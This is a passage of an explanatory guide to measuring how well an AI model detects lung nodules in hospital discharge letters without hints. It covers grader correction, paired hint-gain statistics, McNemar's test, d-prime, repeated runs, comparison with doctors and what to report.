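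The hospital should therefore check its grader against human judgments, though people don't always agree with each other either. In a study by Xi and colleagues, two annotators judged whether models had found the inserted errors and disagreed on 32 of 285 judgments. Where the annotators agreed, the automatic grader accepted 62 of 63 real catches and wrongly accepted 6 of 190 misses. Medical grading can be harder, and in *JHealthBench-L* (2026), two physicians agreed on only 75.6% of the criteria they both judged.

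Once two doctors have graded a sample of letters, the hospital can correct the score for the grader's mistakes, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends. Let *c* be the share of real catches that the grader accepts and *m* the share of misses that it wrongly accepts. Then:

$$\text{true hit rate} = \frac{\text{graded hit rate} - m}{c - m}$$

If the grader accepts 95% of the catches and 15% of the misses, a graded hit rate of 48% means a true rate of about 41%. The sample of doctors' grades adds to this figure's margin of error.

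The grader may also be more accurate on one request than on the other, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) treats such a difference as a warning sign in any comparison. Short answers to the named question are easier to grade than letters. If the grader makes no mistakes on the short answers but is this lenient with letters, the real hint gain is 49 points instead of 42. The hospital needs a separate sample of doctors' grades for each request. The calculations below assume that the grades are right.

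### The hint gain and its margin of error

Because the model saw each record under both requests, the hospital can sort the 200 cases into pairs of results:

| | Caught in the letter | Missed in the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Caught when named | 92 | 88 |
| Missed when named | 4 | 16 |

The hint gain depends only on the cases in which the two results differ. Let *b* be the number caught only when named, *c* the number caught only in the letter and *n* the number of cases:

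$$\text{hint gain} = \frac{b - c}{n} = \frac{88 - 4}{200} = 42\%$$

The 95% margin of error is

$$\pm\, 1.96 \times \frac{\sqrt{b + c - (b-c)^2/n}}{n} = \pm\, 1.96 \times \frac{\sqrt{92 - 35.3}}{200} \approx \pm\, 7 \text{ points}$$

so the gain is probably between 35 and 49 points.

McNemar's test checks whether such a difference could be due to chance. If the named question made no difference, *b* and *c* should be about equal. The test statistic is

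$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{84^2}{92} \approx 77$$

A value above 3.84 would occur less than 5% of the time by chance, so 77 leaves no real doubt that the question helped. Some researchers use a slightly more cautious version of the test, which gives about 75 here. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses that version to compare two ways of scoring the same model.

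The margin of error is more informative than the test, because with enough records even a 1-point gain would pass the test. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models' scores, reports both.

### Does the model detect more, or only report more?

The named question also tripled the false-alarm rate, from 10% to 30%. As with the X-ray questions, naming a finding can make a model more likely to say yes. Some of the 42 points may therefore come from reporting nodules more often rather than from better identifying which patients have them.

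D-prime measures how well a model separates cases from controls, whatever its willingness to report. Imagine that each record gives the model a certain amount of evidence for a nodule. The amounts form one bell curve for the controls and another, further to the right, for the cases. The model reports a nodule when the evidence passes some threshold. D-prime is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations:

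$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes 1.28. For the two requests:

$$d'_{\text{named}} = 1.28 - (-0.52) \approx 1.81 \qquad d'_{\text{routine}} = -0.05 - (-1.28) \approx 1.23$$

*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows that models with similar accuracy can make opposite errors. Two small models had balanced accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64 when deciding whether a request called for a software tool. But one rarely used the tool even when it should have, and the other used it on most requests, including many where it shouldn't have.

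We can estimate the model's hit rate on the named question if it were as cautious there as it is in its letters. With a d-prime of 1.81 and a false-alarm rate of 10%, *z* of the hit rate is 1.81 − 1.28 ≈ 0.52, which corresponds to a hit rate of 70%. The model's greater willingness to report on the named question therefore accounts for 20 points of the gap (90% to 70%), and its poorer discrimination in the letters accounts for the other 22 (70% to 48%).

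This split is rough. With 200 cases and 200 controls, the 70% could easily be anywhere between about 56% and 82%. The split also depends on where we start. If we keep the letters' d-prime of 1.23 and raise their false-alarm rate to 30%, the hit rate rises from 48% to 76%, so willingness accounts for 28 points and discrimination for only 14.

The formula also assumes the two bell curves are equally wide, which they probably aren't for letters. If the model overlooks a nodule completely, the record gives it no more evidence than a control would, but a nodule it notices may give it a lot. The evidence would then vary more among cases than among controls.

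Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, found curves of unequal width in a related task, which used three small models' confidence to separate their right answers to factual questions from their wrong ones. The narrower curve was 0.52 to 0.84 times as wide as the other. If that ratio were 0.6 in the nodule test, the named question would catch 80%, rather than 70%, at the letters' false-alarm rate. Willingness would then account for 10 points and discrimination for 32.

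D-prime is also harder to apply to open answers, because using it means assuming that a change in willingness changes only the threshold. That is roughly right when a model judges a fixed text. In *Represented but misread* (2026), prompts designed to shift models' bias changed d-prime by only 0.14 on average. But when a model writes its own answer, anything that changes its willingness may also change what it writes. Cacioli tried to shift the threshold by raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, and found that this also changed the answers.

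The split can still help a hospital decide what to try. If most of the gain reflects willingness, an instruction in the letter template to report all findings that need follow-up may recover much of it, but with more false alarms. If most of it reflects discrimination, the model probably needs to work differently, for example by listing the abnormal findings before it writes, which helped in Wang and colleagues' study of CT reports.

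### Repeated runs

A model may write a different letter each time it gets the same record. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), which tests how well models support clinical claims with quotations, GPT-5.4-mini scored 60.3, 68.8 and 66.7 on one measure in three runs with identical settings. *LiveClin* (2026), by contrast, reports very little variation over three runs, with the temperature set to zero for most models.

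A hit rate of 48% could mean that the model catches the same 96 nodules every time and never the other 104, or that it has a 48% chance of catching each one. In the second case, having the model write three letters and combining their findings would catch 86% of the nodules, though it would raise the false-alarm rate from 10% to 27% if the errors are independent.

Real results can lie in between. A study cited in *GardenBench* (2026) found that agents' success rate fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when all eight runs had to succeed. If every task had a 60% chance of success on each run, only about 2% would succeed all eight times, so the agents must have been much more reliable on some tasks than on others. Litvak found that running the same models three times caught no more of the 100 planted errors, but pooling different models caught 91, compared with 71 for the best single model.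 This suggests that each model consistently misses some errors that others catch.

The hospital could run each request five times and average the results for each case before calculating the margin of error. Treating the 1,000 letters about the 200 cases as 1,000 separate cases would make the margin look much smaller than it is.

### Comparing the model with doctors

A hit rate of 48% is higher than the rate at one trauma centre, where Thompson and colleagues found that only 25% of lung nodules reached the discharge paperwork. The comparison is rough because the patients and counting rules were different, and the study had no false-alarm rate.

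For a fair comparison, doctors would write letters from the same 400 records and the same routine request, without being told that the study is about nodules. Other doctors would answer the named question. The same graders would then mark the doctors' and the model's letters without knowing which were which. Comparing the two groups of doctors would also give the doctors' hint gain. If it were 40 points, the model's 42 would be no reason to think the model unusually dependent on hints.

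Doctors in a study may have more or less time than usual and no colleagues to ask. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of models' chemical and biological capabilities, calls for testers to state the number of human participants and how their test differed from the model's.

### What to report

A reader needs the following to judge a score for unaided detection:

- The full wording of every request, including any standing instructions and the letter template.
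- The rule for a catch, with examples of letters that narrowly failed it.
- The number of hits and false alarms for each request, and the four counts of paired results.
- The hint gain with its margin of error, and d-prime with the assumption behind it.
- The base rate in the test and the one expected in use.
- Who or what graded the answers, and how often the grader agreed with people on each request.
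- The number of runs, the settings, and the model's exact version and test dates. Litvak gives the dates because companies sometimes update a model without changing its name.
- How any human readers were recruited, what they were told and how long they had.
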